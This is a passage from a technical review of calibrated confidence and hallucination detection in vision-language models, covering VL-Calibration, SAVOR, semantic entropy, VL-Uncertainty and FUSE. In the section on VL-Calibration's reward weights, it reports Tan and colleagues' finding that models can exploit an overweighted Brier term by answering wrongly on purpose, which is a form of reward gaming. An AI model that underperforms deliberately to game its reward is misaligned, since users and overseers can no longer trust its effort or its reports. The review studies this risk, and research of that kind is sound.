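Better AUROC on clean images would not prove that a model's confidence depends on what it sees. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined VL-Calibration, a method that trains a model to state separate confidences for what it sees and how it reasons. The training raised the average AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 0.54 to 0.76. But when the researchers replaced the model's written description of the picture with a different one, its confidence hardly changed in 82–90% of cases, compared with about 40% before training. The model may have learned which questions are hard instead of checking what it saw. It could also have ignored the description and looked at the picture again, so the experiment doesn't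 rule out a visual basis for its confidence.

On present evidence, adding noise to the relevant object is the most promising way to use degraded images. It improved confidence scores on clean images without any labels for correctness, while noise over the whole image did not. The clean–corrupted loss seems mainly to make models less confident about everything, and Du and colleagues' gain on clean images may not come from the noise at all. Training on degraded images remains unproven as a remedy for hallucination on clean ones. It is still useful for tasks such as reading product labels, where damage causes many of the errors, even if models learn only to react to damage.

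A fairly small experiment could clarify what CSP teaches. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the usual noise targets and another on the same pictures with the targets shuffled, then have both rate the same stored answers to RePOPE's corrected questions. If both copies had the same AUROC, practice with percentages would explain the gain. If the first did clearly better, it would have learned something from damaged objects that also applies to absent ones.

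## Does training on the model's own errors work better?

Training on a model's own errors improves the calibration of its stated confidence on clean images more clearly than training on degraded images does. However, most of the evidence comes from math problems and diagrams, and the gains on everyday photographs are small or absent.

In this kind of training, the model answers questions about ordinary pictures, software checks the answers, and the reward depends on how well the stated confidence matches the result. A confident hallucination about a sharp photograph therefore lowers the reward. Calibration through Semantic Perturbation would set a target of 100% for the same answer, because nobody added noise to the picture. However, training on correctness requires questions with known answers, and wrong labels train the model to state the wrong confidence. Du and colleagues also used correctness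 but combined it with a term for noise, and their reward always favours extreme confidence over a value such as 70%.

### A reward for accurate percentages

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple reward for language models that does favour 70% when 70% is right. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

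$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is the Brier score of a single answer.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.7, its reward is $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$ when the answer is right and $-0.49$ when it is wrong, an average of 0.49. If it states 1.0, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, an average of 0.40. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, would give an average reward of 0.70 in both cases, so it provides no incentive to state the lower number.

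For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

Any gap between $q$ and $p$ reduces the reward by the square of the gap, so the best confidence is $p$. At that confidence the reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would be perfectly calibrated, but its reward is 0, which is less than the reward for any real attempt with an accurate confidence.

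Damani and colleagues trained a text-only model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. These are the results on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, others | ECE, others | AUROC, others |
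|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness only, the model's ECE equals its error rate on both sets of data, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the confidence term fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the ECE is still high at 0.21, as the paper acknowledges.

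The trained model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, ECE rose only to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

Training can also take into account how wrong an answer is. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoCaliber*, trained a VLM to name the emotion in a picture. They set its target confidence by how close its guess was to the label. If the label is amusement, a guess of contentment gets a higher target than a guess of anger. They took these guesses from about 43,000 pictures the model had not yet trained on. This was sensible because a model makes fewer mistakes on familiar pictures and would learn to be overconfident from them. But people disagree about emotions in pictures, so low confidence may reflect differences between viewers as much as a misreading by the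 model.

### How VL-Calibration scores what the model sees

To separate misreadings from bad reasoning, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, have the model write a description of the picture and then its reasoning, and state a separate confidence for each. The combined confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}.$$

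The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 1.0, it is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

Software can check the final answer, but the training data has no labels for whether the description is right. Xiao and colleagues estimate a visual certainty for it in three steps:

1. The software hides a random 80% of the image patches and measures how much this changes the model's probabilities for the words of its own description. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$.
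2. It measures the average entropy $H$ of those probabilities with the intact picture.
3. It computes $\log D - \log H$ and rescales the result to a number $S$ between 0 and 1, relative to the other descriptions in the same training batch.

The certainty is high if the words depend strongly on the picture and the model spreads its probability over few alternatives. With the weights used in training, the whole reward is

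$$R = a - 2\,(c - a)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - S)^2.$$

The method perturbs images only to compute $S$. The model never has to answer a question about a masked image or state a lower confidence for one, whereas Ranking-Aware Calibration directly rewards lower confidence on the damaged copy.

The estimate detects some hallucinations better than others. If a model mentions a potted plant because living rooms often have one, hiding most of the picture should hardly change the probability of "plant", so the certainty will be low. If it misreads a 3 as an 8, its answer may depend entirely on the picture and have a high probability, so the certainty will be high even though the reading is wrong. A correct but predictable statement, such as "there is a sofa in the living room", may also get a low score.

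In a check on 1,500 captions by an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B, judged by Gemini 3 Pro rather than a person, the estimate separated right captions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75. The rescaling also gives the descriptions in a batch an average score of roughly one half whether most of them are right or wrong, so $S$ can rank descriptions but isn't the probability that a description is correct.

The kind of damage used in the first step matters little. The trained model's AUROC was 0.763 with masking, 0.758 with blur and 0.749 with noise. Masking only 20% of the patches lowered the AUROC to 0.688, so the estimate apparently depends on removing most of the visual evidence.

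### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on thirteen benchmarks without added degradation. Most of these contain mathematics or science problems with figures. The averages for Qwen3-VL-4B show what each part of the method contributed:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
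| The same, with two confidence scores | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

The full method also adjusts the penalty on individual words of the description by up to 10%, depending on their visual certainty.

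The plain reward for correctness and matching confidence accounts for about four fifths of the fall in ECE and 70% of the rise in AUROC. Asking for two confidence scores without a separate target for the visual one changed almost nothing. Entropy alone helped about as much as masking did, and it requires no masked picture.

An estimated two thirds of the fall in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 came from higher accuracy, and the other third from lower confidence. This estimate assumes that the untrained model was overconfident throughout, which would put its average confidence at about 94%. At the final accuracy of 72.7%, that confidence would have given an ECE of 0.21.

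AUROC is better evidence, because a uniform fall in confidence can't raise it. On Math-Vision, VL-Calibration raised AUROC from 0.501 to 0.800, a far larger gain than Du and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The comparison isn't controlled, because the studies used different models and Du and colleagues measured confidence inside the model.

Photographs give a less favourable picture. The next table combines results from the original paper for A-OKVQA, a set of photographs with questions that require everyday knowledge, with later tests by Yang and colleagues on samples from GQA and from MM-Vet, which mixes several visual skills:

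| Test | Model | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 4B | 0.584 → 0.695 | 0.022 → 0.017 |
| A-OKVQA | 8B | 0.642 → 0.691 | 0.057 → 0.059 |
| GQA | 4B | 0.624 → 0.614 | 0.200 → 0.223 |
| GQA | 8B | 0.610 → 0.600 | 0.338 → 0.246 |
| MM-Vet | 4B | 0.695 → 0.707 | 0.317 → 0.352 |
| MM-Vet | 8B | 0.629 → 0.627 | 0.405 → 0.344 |

Xiao and colleagues highlight a reduction in ECE from 0.112 to 0.017 on A-OKVQA, but the 0.112 is from a competing training method. The untrained 4B model already had an ECE of 0.022. AUROC on A-OKVQA did rise, by 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one.

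AUROC did not rise on GQA, which contains questions about everyday scenes. This is the most relevant result for clean photographs, and it suggests that the model learned something about the kinds of problem it practised on. The samples were small diagnostic sets, so a larger test might find a modest gain, but a gain close to the one on mathematics would be surprising.

Other evidence suggests a visual component. Xiao and colleagues labelled answers to 1,000 sampled problems by hand as visually right or wrong. The untrained model's stated visual confidence was high for both groups, while the trained model's was clearly lower for the misreadings. When they removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%, while the untrained model's fell from 93% to 70%. TIDE teaches a similar reaction directly by training on absent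 images, but VL-Calibration apparently produced it without any such examples.

After training, the model's remaining confident errors were mostly visual. In a manual review of wrong answers with confidence above 0.40, the largest group was hallucinations, in which the model described something absent or misperceived. The method may therefore have made the least progress on the errors that matter most for clean images.

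The weight of 2 on the confidence term is also a risk. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a Brier term with a weight above 1 can reward deliberate mistakes. With a weight of 2 and a 30% chance of being right, a real attempt with accurate confidence gets an average reward of $0.3 - 2 \times 0.21 = -0.12$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

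VL-Calibration raised accuracy even on Math-Vision, where the 4B model got only 17% right before training, so widespread deliberate failure is unlikely. But Tan and colleagues found that language models can exploit such rewards selectively. Comparing accuracy on the hardest questions with the weight at 1 and at 2 would show whether VLMs do too.

### SAVOR: confidence for each visual claim

A single number for a long description doesn't tell a user which object the model invented. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, train a model to attach a confidence to each checkable claim about the picture, as well as to the whole answer. The reward for the claims is

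$$R_{\text{span}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m - v_m)^2,$$

where $c_m$ is the confidence in claim $m$, and $v_m$ is 1 if existing annotations, recognised text or simple object checks support the claim and 0 if they don't. Suppose a model mentions a sofa that is there and a potted plant that is not, each with a confidence of 0.9. The sofa contributes 0.01 to the sum and the plant 0.81, so almost the whole penalty falls on the invented object, which noise-based training has no natural way to single out. The labels have the weakness already seen in POPE, however, because annotators leave out real objects.

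The total reward adds this term, with a weight of 0.2, to a reward for correct answers and a Brier term like that of Damani and colleagues. It also includes a small bonus for groups of answers whose ECE improves. Another term rewards the reply "I am not sure." when most of the model's sampled answers to the question are wrong, and penalises it when the question is answerable. A clean photograph that anyone could read therefore counts as uncertain if the model usually gets it wrong, which is the right criterion for a model's reliability.

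After training, the model returns its answer if the confidence is at least 0.5. If it is lower, the software crops and enlarges the area of the image that received the most attention, and the model answers again. If the new confidence is still below 0.5, the model replies that it is not sure. The model answered a second time for 14.2% of prompts, which made the system 16.5% slower on average.

These are the results for InternVL3-8B. The last two columns refer to adversarial POPE:

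| Training | POPE F1 | AMBER invented objects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 18.2% | 0.175 | 0.645 |
| Correctness only | 90.9 | 8.3% | 0.272 | 0.588 |
| SAVOR | 92.4 | 6.2% | 0.085 | 0.864 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the reduction in hallucination. Without the second look (enlarging part of the picture and asking again), SAVOR's F1 on POPE was 90.5, slightly below the 90.9 for training on correctness only. Its remaining advantage on POPE therefore seems to come from the second look rather than from the confidence training by itself. Calibration wasn't essential for that benefit either. When Ding and colleagues removed the calibration reward but kept the second look, ECE rose to 0.268 but F1 fell only to 91.8. The rewards for individual claims mattered more for descriptions, where leaving them out lowered F1 on AMBER from 80.5 to 77.4.

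An AUROC of 0.864 on adversarial POPE would be the best result for stated confidence on ordinary photographs in any of these training studies, but some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. The model trained only on correctness had an F1 of 89.2 on adversarial POPE, so at most about 12% of its answers were wrong. Even if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be at most about 0.12. The reported ECE of 0.272 would require strong underconfidence, yet Ding and colleagues describe this model as overconfident.

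The HallusionBench results have a similar problem. SAVOR got 68.7% of the questions right, but the paper reports an error rate of 9.4% on the answers that remained after the least confident tenth were withheld. Even if every withheld answer had been wrong, about 24% of the rest would be wrong too, so the two figures can't describe the same set of answers.

The AMBER baseline is also unusually high. Lan and colleagues found that 5.1% of the objects InternVL3-8B mentioned were not in the images, which is lower than the 6.2% reported for SAVOR after training. Different prompts and longer descriptions could explain the difference, but SAVOR's results need independent replication before anyone treats them as a solution.

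### Does the confidence depend on what the model wrote?

Yang and colleagues question whether calibrated confidence reflects how the model reached its answer. They use "trajectory" for everything the model writes before its answer, including its description of the picture and its reasoning. They argue that if the model judged its own work, changing the trajectory should change the confidence.

The test with replaced descriptions mentioned earlier compares the probabilities the model assigns to each confidence score from 0 to 10. Confidence counts as hardly changed if the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.1. With VL-Calibration, the share of cases where confidence hardly changed rose from about 40% to 82–90% for the 4B model, but only from 64–73% to 70–79% for the 8B model.

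In another test, the software prevented the model from attending to parts of its trajectory when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell a little as more words disappeared, up to three quarters of them. When all of them disappeared, it rose again. Yang and colleagues turned this into a score:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\text{trajectory visible}) - \mu(\text{trajectory masked})\big].$$

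TGS stands for Trajectory-Grounding Score, and $\mu$ is the average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model's average confidence is 0.80 with its reasoning and 0.82 without, its TGS-self is −0.02. A positive score means the reasoning raises confidence.

TGS-pair instead compares a good trajectory with a copy that contains one error:

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\text{good}) - \mu(\text{bad})\big].$$

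The error may be in the description, the reasoning or the answer, and the score averages over the three. A bad description might give a wrong number or colour and be otherwise identical. A higher score means that the model is more confident in the good version. These are the averages over ten benchmarks:

| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
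| 4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, untrained | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

The 8B model has the lowest ECE and the lowest TGS-self in the table. The 4B model's negative TGS-self may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.037 to 0.013. The interval for the 8B model barely excludes zero. Both results are better described as no dependence on the trajectory than as dependence in the unwanted direction.

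### How serious is the objection?

The 82–90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and colleagues generated the replacement descriptions with an instruction to stay consistent with the picture and keep the same final answer. Rewording a correct description should not change a model's confidence, so stable confidence may be a good sign. The untrained model's greater sensitivity could have been only a reaction to the wording.

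The masking test, like the replacement test, leaves the picture and the question visible, so a model that based its confidence directly on them would have a TGS-self of about 0 even if that confidence was very accurate. Damani and colleagues' text model also kept most of its calibration without a written analysis of its uncertainty.

TGS-pair has a similar limitation for descriptions and reasoning. When the test inserts a wrong colour into a description, it leaves the correct final answer in place, so a confidence that measures only whether the answer is right should stay high. But VL-Calibration has a separate visual confidence meant to judge the description, and the test uses that confidence for errors in descriptions. A low score there is a real failure, though slightly less serious because another VLM, used as a check, could identify the faulty description in only about three quarters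 of the pairs.

Tests that change the answer strengthen the objection. After VL-Calibration training, swapping in a different candidate answer hardly moved the 4B model's confidence in 78–89% of cases, compared with 58–72% before. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't normally both be right. The written reasoning still pointed to the original answer, which may have kept confidence up, but a model that checks its answers should detect the mismatch. On GQA's everyday scenes, the 8B model's TGS-pair fell from 0.145 to 0.011 after training, so it barely distinguished good trajectories from flawed ones.

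Yang and colleagues also looked at places where the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck". These phrases appeared in 57% of the trajectories after VL-Calibration, and confidence did not systematically fall after them. This is less troubling, because a recheck often confirms the first result.

### Learning the base rate

In their explanation, a model that doesn't inspect its trajectory can still have a low ECE because it has learned base rates, meaning how often it is right on each kind of question. Suppose it answers 90% of questions about printed labels and 50% of counting questions correctly, and gives those percentages as its confidence. As with the degradation detector, its ECE is 0 but its AUROC within each kind of question is 0.5. Even if every image is clean, the user can't tell from the model's confidence which labels it misread.

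The reward used by Damani and colleagues is highest when a model states the true chance that a particular answer is right, but a model that can't estimate that chance does best by stating its average accuracy on similar questions. That average is useful because a user can learn from it that the model is poor at counting, for example, but it doesn't show that the model can notice when it has misread an image.

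Base rates for whole benchmarks can't explain VL-Calibration's results. Its AUROC within single benchmarks ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, and giving every question in a benchmark the same confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5. But each benchmark contains many kinds of question, and base rates for each kind could produce a good part of the AUROC. Math-Vision alone covers 16 mathematical subjects and five levels of difficulty. The disappointing result on GQA fits this explanation, because base rates learned from mathematics and charts would be little help in predicting accuracy on everyday scenes.

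The test with missing pictures shows that question type can't fully explain the model's confidence. The questions stayed the same, yet average confidence fell by 61 points. Confidence evidently depends on whether there is a picture, but this test doesn't establish whether it also depends on what the picture shows.

An experiment could separate the two by changing only the picture. Researchers would collect pairs of clean photographs that differ in the detail that decides the answer, such as a dining table with chairs and the same table without them. The model would receive each photograph with the same question, written reasoning and answer, "Yes, there is a chair," and then state its confidence. The answer is right for only one photograph in each pair, so researchers would measure the share of pairs in which the model gives that one higher confidence, counting ties as half.

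A model that relies on base rates for each type of question would score 0.5, because the text doesn't differ, while one that takes its confidence from the picture would score higher. Repeating the test with the reasoning masked would show whether the written reasoning matters. If the score stayed high, a TGS-self near zero would be harmless.

Software that removes chairs from a photograph can leave traces that might lower a model's confidence. Taking both photographs with a camera avoids this problem. The same pairs would also allow a direct comparison of training methods, which neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues provide. One copy of a model could train on pictures with noise on the relevant object and another on its own errors, with the same number of pictures for each and the untrained model as the baseline.

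## How are hallucinations on clean images detected?

Most detectors sample several answers to the same question and flag the answer if the samples are inconsistent. On ordinary photographs this separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it misses a hallucination that the model repeats every time. Hiding part of the picture exposes some repeated errors, and a second system can expose others if it doesn't make the same mistake. Methods that use a model's internal states add little computation, but the recent ones described here test for missing or unused evidence rather than misread evidence.

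### Measuring disagreement

Token probability is the cheapest warning signal, but it drops when a model could equally well say "sofa" or "couch". Semantic entropy, a method from work on text-only language models, avoids this by comparing meanings:

1. The model answers the question several times. The software picks each word at random according to its probability, so the answers can differ.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other.
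3. The software puts answers with the same meaning into one group.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$:

$$U = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Suppose a photograph shows a jug on a table, and a model is asked five times what is on the table. If it answers "a vase" three times, "a bowl" once and "a lamp" once, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all five answers are the same, the entropy is 0, whether the answer is "a jug", which is correct, or "a vase", which is wrong.

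### VL-Uncertainty

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) changes the input slightly to see whether such answers change. The VLM first answers the original question with almost no randomness. The software then makes five mildly blurred copies of the picture, each blurrier than the last, and a small language model rewords the question five times, more freely each time. The VLM answers one reworded question about each blurred picture, and the software groups these answers and computes their entropy as before. If the entropy is above 1, the method flags the original answer as a hallucination.

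The reasoning is that mild blur leaves the content of a picture intact. A near-sighted person who recognises an object both with and without glasses is probably sure of it. Blur therefore lowers confidence in an answer only if the answer changes, whereas in uncertainty training on degraded images the degradation itself is a reason for lower confidence.

Five answers can split in only seven ways, so it is easy to see what the threshold of 1 does:

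| Split of five answers | Entropy, natural logarithm | Entropy, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.61 | 2.32 |

With natural logarithms, the method flags an answer only if no meaning gets at least three of the five votes. With base 2, it flags any answer with three or more meanings. Neither base can flag an answer to a yes-or-no question if the model replies only "yes" or "no", because two meanings give an entropy of at most 0.67 with natural logarithms or 0.97 with base 2. A test on POPE would therefore need a lower threshold.

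Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models on four benchmarks, counting every wrong answer as a hallucination. They compared their method with plain semantic entropy and with GAVIE, in which a stronger VLM scores the answer. Their measure is the share of answers that a detector classifies correctly. These are some of the results on MM-Vet, in per cent, with a column for what one would get by reversing each of GAVIE's verdicts:

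| Model | GAVIE | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | GAVIE reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.4 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 43.6 | 57.8 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 51.4 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 48.6 |
| InternVL2-26B | 22.5 | 58.7 | 64.2 | 77.5 |

GAVIE's verdicts, when reversed, beat VL-Uncertainty in 8 of the 20 comparisons on the two benchmarks with free-form answers, probably because most answers were wrong and GAVIE accepted most of them. If so, a detector that flagged every answer would score about as well. Detection accuracy is hard to interpret without the model's error rate, and AUROC would have been a better measure.

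VL-Uncertainty beat plain semantic entropy in all 20 of these comparisons, so changing the input probably does help, though the size of the gain is less certain. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, accuracy was 72.5% without changes to the input, 74.3% with rewording alone, 77.1% with blur alone and 82.1% with both. Other ranges of blur gave only 74% to 76%, and a larger rewording model gave 73%. The final settings were the best of those tried on the same 218 questions, so the 82.1% is probably somewhat inflated by chance. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the published table lists the same five semantic entropy values for both halves of the ten models, so at least half of that comparison is unreliable.

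### Errors that a model repeats

If a model calls the blue car red with 98% probability, five samples will all be "red" about 90% of the time ($0.98^5$). With 50 samples, at least one will probably be "blue", but the entropy will still be only about 0.1. More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's distribution, but they don't help here because the distribution is wrong.

Blurring the image and rewording the question can stop a model from repeating some errors. Zhang and colleagues show a wrong answer that a model repeated every time under plain resampling, but not when they altered the inputs. But errors that come from associating certain objects with a type of scene should often persist under both changes. A slightly blurred living room still looks like a living room, so a model that associates living rooms with potted plants is still likely to report one that isn't there. Zheng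 and colleagues found that models often invent the same objects under different prompts, which is consistent with this.

### How well does disagreement work on ordinary photographs?

Zhang and Carlone provide the most useful comparison because they measured error-detection AUROC on photographs without added damage. They had LLaVA-1.5-13B answer each question in three datasets 50 times: OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge; AdVQA, which has deliberately hard questions; and VQAv2. VQAv2 is the closest to a test on clean images, since crowd workers rarely gave the photograph as the reason people's answers differed.

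| Method | What it measures | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Entropy | Token probabilities of the sampled answers | 0.763 | 0.698 | 0.639 |
| Neighborhood Consistency | Agreement across reworded questions | 0.761 | 0.512 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread across groups of meanings | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| UMPIRE | Spread of the answers' internal vectors | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
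| FUSE | Spread of the vectors and uncertainty about the input | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy clearly outperformed the token-probability score on VQAv2 and AdVQA. Rewording the question without changing the image did worse than plain resampling on all three datasets, which suggests that rewording was not the main source of VL-Uncertainty's gains.

FUSE is Zhang and Carlone's own method. It takes the model's internal vector for the last word of each of the $n$ answers and stacks the vectors into a matrix $R$. The spread of the answers is then

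$$\tilde{V} = \log\det(RR^\top),$$

which is large if the vectors point in many directions and small if they are nearly the same. The second component is an estimate of how ambiguous the picture and question are. CLIP normally represents each of them as one point, and FUSE trains an extra model that turns the point into a distribution. A wide distribution means an ambiguous input. This gives a first guess of the uncertainty, $m_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$, which FUSE then updates with the answers:

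$$m_{\text{post}} = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + n(\tilde{V} - a)/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n^2/\tau^2}.$$

The constants $a$ and $\tau^2$ come from the number of answers and the length of the vectors. With 50 answers and vectors of several thousand numbers, $n^2/\tau^2$ is very large, so the first guess hardly matters unless its variance is tiny. This fits the results, in which UMPIRE, which also uses the spread of the vectors but has no estimate for the input, scores only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than FUSE. FUSE's ability to find errors on these photographs seems to come almost entirely from disagreement among the answers.

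FUSE therefore has the same problem with repeated errors. If all 50 answers are the same hallucination, their vectors are nearly identical and the spread is low. The input estimate is unlikely to help, because it uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA. If CLIP gives two different pictures almost the same vector, their input estimates will also be almost the same.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 can also withhold many correct answers when it is set to block most wrong ones. In Zhang and Carlone's results, if FUSE let through only 10% of the wrong answers, it would withhold about 36% of the correct answers on VQAv2 and 63% on OKVQA. If it let through only 1%, it would withhold 73% and 91%. Some wrong answers are evidently as stable as the most stable correct ones. A few may actually be correct but marked wrong, because the study required an exact match with the reference answer.

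FUSE also had the lowest ECE, at about 0.04 on each dataset, though it used 500 labelled questions to set its scale. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the results may not carry over to newer models.

### Flawed photographs or wrong answers?

Wang and colleagues tested nine uncertainty methods on their VizWiz photographs, with 150 in the clean set and 150 in each of three flawed sets. Their AUROC measures something different from Zhang and Carlone's. It is the chance that a flawed example gets a higher uncertainty than a clean one, whether or not the answers are right. These are the results for four of the methods on photographs with a poor image:

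| Method | Kosmos-2 | LLaVA | Qwen-VL | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Word overlap between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.27 | – |

How well detection works depends more on the model than on the method. Semantic entropy separates poor photographs from clean ones well with Qwen-VL but hardly at all with GPT-4o-mini. When Qwen-VL rated its own answers, its confidence was usually higher for the poor photographs. One possible reason is that it correctly labelled questions about these photographs unanswerable and gave those answers high confidence, but the study doesn't test this.

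The study also reports F1 at the best threshold for each method. Many of these values are 0.67, the score a method would get by flagging every photograph if half of them were flawed.

A perfect detector of image degradation would get an AUROC of 1 on this test, so a high AUROC wouldn't show that a method finds hallucinations on clean images.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested hallucinations directly, using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They altered the picture or the question, recorded whether a correct answer became wrong, and measured how this outcome correlated with the change in uncertainty. The correlation was weak and varied between models. Blur was one of the most harmful changes, turning 64.7% of Qwen-VL's answers about attributes from right to wrong, but the uncertainty scores had little relation to which answers became wrong. Uncertainty scores can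 rise on flawed inputs in general without identifying which ones cause errors.

By this definition, an error counts as a hallucination only if the model answered correctly on the clean image. If a model calls a red cube blue in the original scene, that error is not counted. VLM-UQBench is therefore good evidence that current scores are unreliable on damaged inputs, but it does not show how well they perform on clean ones.

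### Removing the evidence

Another approach starts from what should happen if an answer really comes from the picture. Suppose a model says that a banana is yellow. The software finds the banana, covers it and asks again. If the model still says "yellow", the colour in the picture can't have been the reason. A finer version compares the probability of the original answer $y$ with the full picture $x$ and with the covered picture $x'$:

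$$D = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x').$$

A value near 0 means that the covered part made little difference.

Covering the object in question and asking again works well for detecting errors that come from language priors. A model that calls a green banana yellow because bananas usually are will say "yellow" in every sample, so semantic entropy will be 0 and won't flag the error. The model will still say "yellow" when the banana is covered, which shows that its answer didn't depend on seeing the banana.

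However, the test only shows that an answer lacks support, and an unsupported answer can still be right. In the earlier example, 95% of bananas were yellow. Out of 100 bananas, a model that always answers "yellow" would fail the test on all 100 but be wrong about only 5, so the other 95 failures would be false alarms.

VL-Uncertainty treats a changed answer as suspicious, while the evidence-removal test treats an unchanged answer as suspicious. Both are sensible, because slight blur leaves the evidence in place and covering the object removes it. The two tests together distinguish more cases than either alone:

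| Answer | After slight blur | After removing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading of the picture | Usually the same | Usually changes |
| Hesitant guess | Often changes | Often changes |
| Answer from expectation | The same | The same |
| Repeated misreading, such as a 3 read as an 8 | Usually the same | Usually changes |

The last row has the same pattern as the first. A repeated misreading depends on the picture just as a correct reading does, so neither test can detect it.

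Choosing what to remove is also difficult. When Zhang and colleagues erased random squares instead of blurring, detection accuracy fell to 64.7%, about ten points below the result with the unaltered image. Some correct answers presumably changed because the squares covered the evidence for them. If the model invents a potted plant, there is no plant in the image to cover. One could instead cover the area the model attends to, or most of the image, as Xiao and colleagues did for their visual certainty score.

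Covering an object can also leave its outline visible. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, a black silhouette was usually enough for a model to report the object, so a model may pass or fail the test because of the patch's shape.

### Probes for mirages

The simplest version of evidence removal takes away the whole picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used this to label answers by whether they depended on the picture, then tested whether a probe, a small classifier, could predict those labels from the model's internal states. If the probe works, a developer could recognise answers that don't depend on the picture without running the model a second time.

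They asked questions from medical and college-level benchmarks with and without the picture and labelled the answer given with the picture:

- **Mirage-like:** the model gives the same answer without the picture, in similar words.
- **Not mirage-like:** without the picture, the model says that it can't answer or is uncertain.
- **Ambiguous:** the model answers without the picture too, but differently. They left these cases out.

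None of these labels depends on whether the answer is correct, so a mirage-like answer may be right and an answer with the opposite label may be a misreading.

A probe could reach a high accuracy by learning which topics produce mirages. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for cases in which the rewording changed the label. They then trained probes on pairs of answers about the same picture and nearly the same question, one with each label. As a control, they trained a simple text classifier on the words of the answers. These are accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives about 50%:

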